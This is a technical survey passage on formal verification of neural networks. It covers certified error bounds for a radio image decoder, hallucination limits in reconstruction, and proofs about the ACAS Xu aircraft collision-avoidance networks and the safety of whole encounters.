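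The decoder also enlarges its picture in stages by transposed convolution, which places a scaled copy of a small pattern of weights on a larger grid for each input value. Le and colleagues replaced each of these layers with two simpler operations, first copying each value across a block and then applying an ordinary convolution. In one dimension, copying turns (p, q) into (p, p, q, q), and convolving that with weights (v0, v1) gives the same result as placing scaled copies of (v0, v0 + v1, v1) two steps apart. The replacement is therefore a transposed convolution with a restricted pattern of weights. They had to retrain the decoder, so the proofs apply to the new version, whose picture quality differed from the original's by at most 0.35 dB.

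The remaining problem was the rotation, which turns all the symbols in a transmission by the same unknown angle. A box with a separate range for each coordinate allows one symbol to turn clockwise while its neighbour turns anticlockwise. At 10 degrees, the rotation widens each coordinate's range by up to 17 per cent of the symbol's strength in each direction, and the effects add up over hundreds of coordinates. Le and colleagues instead made h an input to the verifier, with one range for each of its two real coordinates, and added a layer in front of the decoder that multiplies every symbol by h. The transmitted symbols are known when the verifier runs, so this layer is linear and bound propagation handles it exactly. The ranges for h still include a few impossible values, but only two inputs describe the rotation, however many symbols there are.

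### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

These changes let the verifier run on the large model, but its bounds were useless at every noise level tested. Each layer can amplify the differences that reach it, and the limits widen with them. Le and colleagues therefore continued training the decoder with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, a method called GloRo. The new training objective is

mean squared error + λ·(K·r)²/(2k),

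where r is the greatest distance by which noise and rotation can move the received symbols, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and K is the product of the layers' constants. A convolution's constant is the most by which it can stretch any input. Copying each value into a two-by-two block has a constant of 2, and the final sigmoid has 1/4.

Twenty rounds of this training cut the large model's constant from 215.6 to 25.5 and the small model's from 41.9 to 6.5. The training program uses repeated multiplication to estimate how much each convolution can stretch its input. Shukla and Nair warn that this approximation cannot certify a Lipschitz constant, but the certificates here don't rely on it because they come from bound propagation on the trained network.

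The constant alone would give a weak guarantee. When the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB) and there is no rotation, r is about 1.5 for the large model. A constant of 25.5 then guarantees only that the root-mean-square pixel change due to noise is at most about 0.70. Bound propagation on the same trained model guarantees a mean error of at most 0.08.

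### Certified error and picture quality

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both the original and the output, so no pixel can be wrong by more than 1. A mean error bound above 1 therefore holds for every possible decoder, including one that outputs random pixels. The verifier can still return such a bound because it overestimates the possible error. Even a bound of 0.5 doesn't show that the decoder removes noise, since a plain mid-grey image is within 0.5 of any original.

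| Model | Bound at 30 dB, before and after training | Median bound, separate and shared rotation | Quality lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.72 dB |
| Medium | 0.19, 0.08 | 0.43, 0.27 | 1.14 dB |
| Large | above 1, 0.08 | 0.46, 0.27 | 2.01 dB |

The bounds at 30 dB assume no rotation, while the medians cover all the noise levels and angles tested. A loss of 2.01 dB means about 59 per cent more mean squared error, nearly as much as Le and colleagues had avoided by keeping the PReLUs. The training that caused this loss also gave the large model its only useful bounds. The small model lost 0.72 dB, and its bound did not improve at 30 dB but fell from 1.23 to 0.53 at 10 dB. The large model's bound at 10 dB was still 0.85 after training, worse than the guarantee for plain grey.

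Le and colleagues tested 350 cases, combining ten photographs, five noise levels and seven tolerances between 0.25 and 0.40, all with rotations of up to 10 degrees. With Lipschitz training and the shared rotation, the verifier certified 192 cases, compared with 19 when each symbol had its own range. Without Lipschitz training, it certified none either way. The cases are not independent, because a single bound below 0.25 counts as seven successes, so the tenfold gain depends partly on the choice of tolerances. The tolerances are also generous, since a photograph whose pixels all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 differs from a plain grey image by at most 0.4 at any pixel. The remaining cases are undecided rather than refuted, because the method neither splits the problem nor searches for counterexamples.

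A mean also conceals where the errors are. A mean error of 0.128 would allow an 11-by-11-pixel patch in a 32-by-32 photograph to turn from black to white if the rest stayed perfect. For some uses it makes more sense to specify the decision that depends on the picture. The same four researchers did this earlier in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026). They joined an encoder, a decoder and a classifier into one network and checked whether blur, channel noise and a deliberate attack could together change the class. They proved 263 of 600 properties stating that the class would not change. These proofs cover the classifier's answer but not the picture's accuracy for any other purpose.

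### A test over a real radio link

Le and colleagues also sent pictures between two inexpensive radio transceivers. They measured the link with 300 probe transmissions, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.4 dB and a phase error of at most 5.4 degrees in 99 per cent of the measurements. For those conditions, they computed a certified error bound for each of ten photographs, one from each of ten classes, and sent each photograph 30 times. The worst mean error in these 300 transmissions was 0.082, and the largest certified bound was 0.128. Each photograph's worst error was between 38 and 65 per cent of its own bound.

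The experiment tested whether the verified set was a good model of the link, and found no evidence against this for ten photographs sent over a link with little noise. The tighter encoding assumes that all the symbols turn by the same angle, but Le and colleagues measured the phase error separately for each radio frequency in the signal, so this assumption remains uncertain. Symbols that turn by different angles fall outside the verified set unless the allowance for noise covers the difference.

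They suggest that a receiver could recompute its certificate whenever the link changes, since this takes about a tenth of a second. However, the calculation needs the original photograph and the transmitted symbols, which a receiver does not have. The receiver could recompute bounds for stored test pictures, but not for the picture it has just received.

### When two clean images fit the same data

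Some errors are beyond the reach of any decoder. Suppose that two clean images, x and x′, could both have produced the received data y. The decoder returns one image, D(y), and the distances satisfy

‖x − D(y)‖ + ‖D(y) − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖.

At least one of the two errors is therefore at least half the distance between x and x′. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, use this limit to study hallucinations, which are realistic details in a reconstruction that are absent from the original. A decoder that always returns a realistic image consistent with the data can still be wrong by as much as the full distance between x and x′.

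Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a decoder returns realistic images and is stable, meaning its output hardly changes under any allowed noise, it must hallucinate some details whenever the data are ambiguous. It returns nearly the same image for a range of data, some of which could have come from a different image. Lipschitz training makes a decoder more stable, but that does not prevent these hallucinations.

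Researchers trained networks to restore 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from blurred 12-by-12 versions. No two digits in the data set had exactly the same small version, and a network trained without noise reconstructed the first 100 test images almost perfectly. Networks trained with noise hallucinated, and more noise led to more hallucinations. In one case, a network reconstructed a 4 as a convincing 9. When the researchers tried another 50 noisy inputs, every output was closer to that 9 than to the 4.

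Comparing a reconstruction with the measurements would not reveal such an error, because both digits fit the measurements. *One-Bin Fourier Challenges for Dimension-Free Reconstruction Certification* (2026) gives another example, in which a network trained on pictures of ellipses reconstructed a checkerboard incorrectly even though its output matched all 830 measured values exactly.

The same inequality means that a valid closeness proof for one image can imply a large error on another. Suppose a verifier proves a mean error of at most 0.128 for x on every input in a set, and one of those inputs could also have come from x′. If x and x′ differ by 0.4 on average, the decoder's error on x′ for that input is at least 0.272. The compressed-sensing proofs excluded such pairs. Le and colleagues' proofs do not, because they verified each photograph separately. Their large model compresses 3,072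 pixel values into 512 numbers, and any continuous encoder that does this must give some different pictures the same symbols. It is unknown whether any of those pictures look like real photographs.

Iagaru and colleagues search for ambiguous pairs by checking which images in a data set fit the same measurements and finding the two that are furthest apart. Half that distance is a lower limit on the worst error of any decoder, however it was trained. Finding no pair is not evidence of safety, because the data set may lack the second image. When they find a pair, the only remedy is to change the measurements by recording more data or reducing the noise.

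## Aircraft collision advice: properties of the network alone

A network that advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision receives a few physical quantities, such as a distance and two speeds, unlike a picture decoder, which handles thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Engineers can therefore specify in feet and degrees what the network should do. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has been a standard test case for verifying such properties since 2017.

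### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the advice in advance, with an optimisation that balances collision risk against needless alerts, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in that table.

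The table took more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for hardware certified for aircraft, so Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes. These networks are research prototypes and are not part of the deployed standard.

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance and direction from the aircraft being advised to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two are limited to nine times from 0 to 100 seconds and five kinds of advice, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network passes the other five quantities through six layers of 50 ReLUs and returns five scores. One score is for "clear of conflict" (COC), meaning no turn is needed. The other four are for weak turns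 (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces scores for every situation between the entries. Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work cannot cover all of these situations.

### The properties in numbers

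Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with their verifier, Reluplex. The table below lists eight of them and gives Reluplex's total running time. Speeds are in feet per second. The 2026 results come from the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away, speed at most 60; own speed at least 1,145 | COC scores at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 undecided; 110 hours | Holds for all 45 |
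| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC is not the worst advice | Fails for 35 of 36; 23 hours | Fails for 39 of 45 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, approaching head-on; own speed at least 980, intruder's at least 960 | COC is not the best advice | Holds for all 42; 8 hours | Holds for 42 of 45 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying the same way but slower | COC is not the best advice | Holds for all 42; 3 hours | Holds for 42 of 45 |
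| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, ahead on the left, flying the opposite way | Strong right is best | Holds; 5 hours | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, well off the nose, flying the opposite way | COC is best | Holds; 50 hours | Holds |
| 7 | Any position, heading and speed; 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost | A strong turn is never best | Undecided | Fails |
| 8 | Intruder behind on the right, flying roughly the same way; 100 seconds as above; previous advice weak left | Weak left or COC is best | Fails; 11 hours | Fails |

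Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network. Property 9, which requires a strong left turn for a nearby intruder, and Property 10, which requires COC for a distant one, both hold.

The formal properties often cover far fewer inputs than their written descriptions suggest. Katz and colleagues summarise property 6 as advising COC whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away, but its formal version covers only intruders more than 40 degrees off the nose whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite. Properties 1 and 2 apply to a small region of the input space where the own aircraft is very fast and the intruder nearly stationary. That region is about one part in 5,000 of the space defined by the ranges in property 7.

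### How Reluplex postpones splitting

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a set of equations and a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its limits, the algorithm changes it and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every value is within its limits or it can show that no solution exists.

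ReLUs aren't linear, so Reluplex represents each one with two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows the two to be mismatched. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time. Suppose y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, and the verifier is searching for an input that makes y at least 0.5. All values start at zero. Reluplex raises y to 0.5 and, to satisfy the equation for y, raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That output doesn't match the ReLU's input, which is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. Now x must be 0.5, the second ReLU has input −0.5 and output 0, and all the constraints hold. Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without deciding in advance whether either ReLU was active.

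Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable, which often shows that a ReLU can have only one state. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tighter limits determined the states of all the others. The deepest chain of splits for property 8 had 69 levels, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

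Postponing the splits made a large difference in 2017. Given four hours for each of eight easy test problems, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

### What the first proofs found

The completed checks of the ten properties took about ten days of computing in total. The most useful result was probably that property 8 failed. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

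Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. At the largest radius, the advice stayed the same around three of them and changed around the other two. Such a change is not necessarily a fault, because the advice has to switch from one turn to another somewhere, and even a good network will fail the test at any input close enough to that boundary. The ten properties avoid this problem because they specify which advice is acceptable, though most do so only loosely.

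### Property 2 and its intention

Katz and colleagues list ruling out unnecessary turns as the first aim of their properties. For a distant, slow intruder, property 2 requires only that COC does not have the highest score, although the natural requirement would be that it has the lowest. Suppose a network gives COC a score of 40, the two weak turns 10 and 20, and the two strong turns 30 and 50. The network satisfies property 2, yet the aircraft turns because a weak turn has the lowest score. A proof of property 2 therefore guarantees very little, but a counterexample is a strong result because it shows that the network can give every turn a better score than COC.

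Property 1 limits COC's score to 1,500, but the advice depends on how the scores compare with each other, so this limit alone does not determine the advice. The two properties cover the same situations, and 39 networks satisfy property 1 but fail property 2. Each of these networks therefore has an input for which COC scores highest, making it the worst advice, even though all five scores are at most 1,500.

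Reluplex was used to test property 2 on 36 networks, all for cases where the previous advice was a turn, and it found counterexamples in 35 of them. Katz and colleagues report that these failures were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice. That may be a reasonable design, but if so, property 2 was not a requirement for these networks.

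The 2026 results weaken this explanation. The competition also tested the nine networks for which the previous advice was COC, and five of them fail property 2 as well, even though a bias towards repetition would favour COC there. One possible reason for these failures is that the property does not restrict the intruder's direction. If the intruder is 55,948 feet straight ahead, the aircraft could meet in about 46 seconds at these speeds, so a turn may be sensible.

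At least one recent paper, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), reverses property 2. It describes the property as requiring that COC is not the best advice, and counts an input as unsafe when COC has the lowest score. By that definition, a network would be unsafe whenever its advice for a distant, slow intruder was not to turn. The mistake is easy to make, since most classifiers choose the output with the highest score, and properties 3 and 4 do forbid COC from being best. If the paper's experiments used the condition as described, their "unsafe" probabilities measure how often the network gives the desired advice.

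### The same properties in 2026

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 instances. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers settled every instance: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47.

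Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the property, but the numbering clearly follows the order of the properties. Read that way, the results contain six failures of properties 3 and 4, on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. In those networks, the previous advice was COC and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. An intruder less than 1,800 feet ahead will have passed safely above or below by then, so COC can be the right advice. The six counterexamples come from applying the properties to networks they were not meant to cover.

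The violation of property 7 is more serious. Reluplex ran out of time on this property in 2017, but α,β-CROWN now finds a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. In it, the network recommends a strong turn even though the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The four networks left undecided for property 1 are now known to satisfy it. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks, while Reluplex's 41 proofs took 2.7 hours on average. Some of that speedup comes from newer hardware.

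Reluplex appears to have got one result wrong. It reported only one of the 36 networks it tested on property 2 as satisfying the property, whereas the 2026 verifiers proved that two do. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex could not fully guarantee sound answers because it used floating-point arithmetic. Rounding error is a likely cause, though nobody appears to have traced this case.

These instances no longer distinguish the best verifiers from one another. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settles 92 of the 186. Another benchmark was designed to make old problems hard again by rewriting networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but have more ReLUs whose state is undecided. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also solved all 120 of its instances.

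### Comparing two runs or two networks

Each of the ten properties constrains one network on one input. Some reasonable requirements involve two inputs or two networks, and the standard language for specifying properties to verifiers could not express them directly until this year. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extended the language so that a property can refer to the same network twice, or to two networks with the same structure and different weights. Verifiers can then reuse results from one copy when they bound the other.

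Naming a network twice makes it possible to specify monotonicity, which means that raising one input never moves a chosen output the wrong way. If x and x′ are identical except that x′ has a larger distance, for example, a monotonicity property might be

COC score at x′ ≤ COC score at x.

The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity instances on 31 ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity fails in all 50, and four verifiers found every counterexample. The competition report does not describe this benchmark, so it is unclear which inputs and scores the instances compare, or how large the violations are. A tiny score change in the wrong direction counts as a failure even if the advice stays the same.

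Monotonicity may also be the wrong requirement. Suppose that two aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined 1,000 feet per second and will lose vertical separation in 40 seconds. An intruder 10,000 feet away passes after 10 seconds, while the vertical gap is still safe, but one 40,000 feet away arrives just as the gap closes. COC should score worse for the more distant intruder, so a network that satisfied the inequality above would give poor advice.

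The other new benchmark compares ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure but different weights. According to Roy and colleagues, such comparisons can show that a network behaves the same way after retraining, or after its weights are rounded to save memory. If every score of the new network is within δ of the old one's, and the old network's best advice beats all others by more than 2δ, both networks give the same advice. The new network therefore also repeats any wrong advice that the old one prefers by that margin.

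α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of these instances, proving 46 and refuting 4. The next best tool, PyRAT, settled 40. The competition report doesn't describe this benchmark either, so the tolerance and the size of the input regions are unknown. The results still show progress on a type of problem that was out of reach for these networks in 2017. Katz and colleagues had tried to prove that small input changes cause only small score changes everywhere, which also requires two copies of a network and twice as many ReLUs, and had succeeded only on small networks.

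### Good advice at one moment

In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. An immediate strong turn would move the own aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but advice would have to come much earlier to prevent the collision.

The ten properties are also open-loop. They don't account for how each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and helps select the network for the next call. None of them rules out a strong left turn followed by a strong right turn a moment later. Property 9 even requires a reversal, from weak right to strong left, and whether that helps depends on how quickly the aircraft responds and what the intruder does.

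Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, leaving that to future work. They suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of the table-based controller, which tried to identify regions of states in which no collision can occur.

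## Aircraft collision advice: whether the aircraft stay apart

The ten properties in the previous section each apply to a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on all the advice given during an encounter and on how both aircraft move. The aim is to rule out a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) review how engineers build such systems and regulators approve them. They put the chance that an NMAC is a collision below one in ten.

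### Two aircraft in one model

Take a map that moves with the own aircraft, with x measured straight ahead and y to the left. Let ψ be the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's, u the own aircraft's turn rate and w the intruder's, with left turns positive. The intruder's position on this map changes as follows:

dx/dt = v_int·cos ψ − v_own + u·y

dy/dt = v_int·sin ψ − u·x

dψ/dt = w − u

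The terms u·y and u·x appear because the map turns with the own aircraft. In a head-on approach without turns, ψ is 180 degrees and x shrinks each second by the sum of the two speeds. The network controls only u, which it sets every second by choosing one of its five kinds of advice.

Whether the aircraft stay apart depends heavily on how the intruder, the pilot and the sensors are allowed to behave. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studied HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* studied the ACAS Xu networks themselves.

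| Study | Speeds, own and intruder (feet per second) | Intruder | Pilot | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, horizontal | 200 and 185 | Straight, or turning very slightly | Responds at once | Exact, then with 5% position error |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | Not modelled | Level flight | Responds at once, then up to 3 seconds late | Exact |
| *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* | 700 and 600 | Straight | Responds at once, to advice based on positions 1 second old | Exact, with a range of 8,000 feet |
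| Bak and Tran | 100–1,200 and 0–1,200 | Straight | Responds at once | Exact |

In the horizontal models, "clear of conflict" means flying straight or nearly so, but a real pilot who receives that advice is free to turn.

### Searching forwards from the start of an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of HorizontalCAS into 74.1 million small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier called ReluVal to find all the advice the network might give there. They then assumed that any of this advice could apply anywhere in the cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The search adds newly reached cells to a set until it finds a near midair collision (NMAC) or the set stops changing. If the set stops changing without an NMAC, the aircraft will always stay apart, because they can't reach any cell outside it.

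For HorizontalCAS, the computed set stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, and the aircraft never came closer than 1,046 feet. The proof holds only if the intruder flies exactly straight and the own aircraft turns at exactly the assumed rates. When slightly different turn rates were allowed, the set included an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts, and the new version tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. They could not prove safety at all when the two aircraft flew at equal speeds.

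The proof also failed with position errors of up to 5 per cent. Many of the enlarged cells could produce both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the model allowed the system to reverse its advice repeatedly until the aircraft met. A three-second pilot delay caused similar reversals in VerticalCAS. If the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, the pilot's aircraft may pass above the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. The proof succeeded again after a rule was added to block a second reversal.

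These failed proofs do not show that the aircraft can collide, because the computed set combines the worst advice from one corner of a cell with the worst position from another corner.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran searched in the other direction and needed no verifier for the network. Their system rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, but it does not round the aircraft's actual motion. The network therefore receives only finitely many different inputs, and running it on each one shows all the advice it can give. The method works for any size of network and any type of layer.

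The search begins with every possible NMAC. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can be placed at the origin, flying east. Position is divided into 500-foot squares, speed into ranges of 100 feet per second and heading into ranges of 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 squares for the own aircraft's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 240 for its heading and 12 for the intruder's speed. There are also five possible previous pieces of advice and two vertical cases, in which the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or still converging vertically. Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 starting sets.

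For each set, the program computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. On a fixed map, a steady turn simply rotates the own aircraft's velocity (vx, vy):

dvx/dt = −u·vy and dvy/dt = u·vx.

These equations are linear, so multiplying the whole set by one matrix takes it back exactly one second. For example, one second ago, an aircraft now heading north at 200 feet per second in a strong right turn was about 200 feet further south and pointed 3 degrees further left. The program runs the network on every grid cell that the earlier set touches and discards the cells where the network would have given different advice.

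The program repeats this second by second. If no cells remain, the encounter cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the program has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC. Rounding may have caused it, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original network. If the replay doesn't end in an NMAC, they make the grid finer and search again.

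They prove that repeated refinement eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds an NMAC in the original one. A proof for the rounded system does not cover the original network, which may give different advice between grid points.

### The encounters that ended in an NMAC

On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the first counterexample usually took less than a minute. All the encounters below involve the original network.

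In the most worrying one, a fast intruder (1,100 feet per second) came up from behind a slow own aircraft (114 feet per second). By the equations above, they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if both had flown straight. The network kept advising right turns, which took the own aircraft back across the intruder's path. After 54 seconds they were 254 feet apart.

In another case, the network advises a weak right turn almost as soon as the intruder comes into range, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. A steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept them about 2,700 feet apart, so the direction of the turn seems to matter more than its timing. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range would help by allowing an earlier turn.

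In the longest encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the NMAC, it passes directly behind the own aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs for the network. The network's advice switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump in bearing the likely cause. The usual remedy is to give a network the sine and cosine of an angle, which do not jump.

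Some of these encounters lie outside normal operation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder exceeds that limit in three of the four encounters that Bak and Tran describe in detail, though not in the 159-second one. Bak and Tran took their speed ranges from the networks' training data.

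The same limit reduces the value of the main safety proof, which took 32 minutes. The proof covers own speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and almost all of that range is above 600 knots. It also checks for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

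Random simulation rarely finds such encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, which averaged about 17 NMACs per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were still converging vertically. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no NMAC involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

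Bak and Tran also ran their method at the speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. It proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. The forward method took 227 processor-hours on smaller networks. However, the forward proof covers every input to the network, including those between grid points.

### How acceptable advice adds up to a collision

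The ten properties cover a few combinations of position, heading and speed, and the encounter in which the intruder comes from behind never passes through any of them. A network could therefore satisfy all ten and still steer an aircraft into the intruder's path.

Wider coverage alone would not ensure that the aircraft stay apart. A property might require a turn whenever an intruder is ahead on a collision course. A network that alternates between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy this property, but the heading would never change by more than 3 degrees and the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. Each piece of advice would be reasonable if the pilot kept following it. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer call properties that cover only a single call to the network "sanity checks".

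A property of a single network call can guarantee separation if it accounts for the future. Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this on a simple game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the own aircraft but can accelerate only three-quarters as hard.

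They sort the states by what the own aircraft can still achieve against the worst possible intruder:

- In a safeable state, it can still escape at the next step whatever it does now.
- In a critical state, it can still escape at the next step only if it acts correctly now.
- In an unsafe state, no action now guarantees an escape.

If the network acts correctly in every critical state, the aircraft never moves from a safeable or critical state into an unsafe one. It is therefore enough to check the network once in each critical state instead of following whole encounters. For each of these states, Genin and colleagues compute how hard the own aircraft must accelerate to pass safely above or below, and a solver checks whether the network's output meets either limit.

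Only 185,000 of the 23.2 million cells were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of these and found counterexamples in more than 90 per cent of the rest. Random tests would have made the network look much better, since only 9.9 per cent of sampled encounters reached a critical cell. However, the game is far simpler than ACAS Xu, and sorting the states requires solving the worst case in advance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also derives conditions for single outputs that guarantee safety for unlimited time, and applies them to vertical collision advice.

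### Running the network only where it matches the table

Another response is to treat the original lookup table as the specification and require the network to reproduce it. A safety net does this by storing the table's advice for every input where the network's advice differs. The system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran newly trained networks at every grid point of the tables and stored the points where the networks' advice differed from the tables'. The HorizontalCAS networks matched the tables at 99.65 per cent of the points, and the complete system takes up 4.76 MiB. The VerticalCAS networks matched at 97.77 per cent, and their system takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for stored corrections. Both systems take less than 0.05 milliseconds per answer on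 a desktop processor.

The paper describes the HorizontalCAS result as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude, but that figure compares it with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, a much larger system. The HorizontalCAS table takes 40.6 MB according to Julian and Kochenderfer, about eight times as much as its safety net. Even that eightfold figure overstates the saving, because the table holds five scores for each point and the new networks return only the best advice. A plain list of the best advice needs only one byte for each of HorizontalCAS's 2,151,680 points, so it would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net.

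For VerticalCAS, the plain list would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would shrink their version to about 20 MiB, but the plain list would also shrink, to 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine kinds of advice. The networks therefore contribute little on these two systems. They might be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, where the speeds also vary, though Christensen and colleagues expect a much larger safety net there.

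The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and in flight the system rounds the actual state to the nearest one. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 50,000 feet rounding can shift the intruder sideways by about 3,900 feet. An earlier safety net from 2021 used verifiers to prove agreement throughout boxes of inputs, but only for one pair of speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

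### Storing the table without a network

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. For the rule "(a and b) or (b and c)", a full tree needs seven questions to cover every case, but a diagram that starts with b needs only three. The answer is no whenever b is false, and otherwise depends on whether a or c is true.

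ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five kinds of previous advice, with nearly 90 million states in each. Boniol and colleagues number the values of every input and write each state as 30 binary digits, so that each question in their diagrams concerns one digit. Neighbouring values differ by a single digit in this numbering, and neighbouring states usually have the same advice, so many branches are identical. Reordering the questions also cut one diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

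| Form | Size per table | Average time, desktop | Longest time, desktop | Average time, small embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs | Does not fit |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs | 514 µs |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 2,640 µs | 7 µs |

All these times are far below the one second available, so the main advantage of the diagram is that it gives the table's advice in every state. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the ACAS Xu networks with the tables. They found that the networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it requires a turn. Some of these differences may be minor, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one.

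The diagrams also help explain two of the failures in the previous section. The networks violate property 7, on needless strong turns, and property 8, on an intruder behind, but the corresponding tables satisfy both. This suggests that compressing the tables into networks introduced the faults. In other cases the tables themselves violate a property, including property 7 when the previous advice was a weak turn, and an engineer has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

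The diagrams discard the scores that ACAS X uses in flight. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring grid points. Suppose a left turn scores 1 and a right turn 3 at one point, where lower is better, and they score 10 and 4 at the next. Two-fifths of the way across, the interpolated scores are 4.6 and 3.4, so a right turn is better, but the nearest grid point still gives a left turn. ACAS X also averages scores over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain, and combines them when there is more than one intruder. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't handle several intruders. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because their networks no longer produce the original scores.

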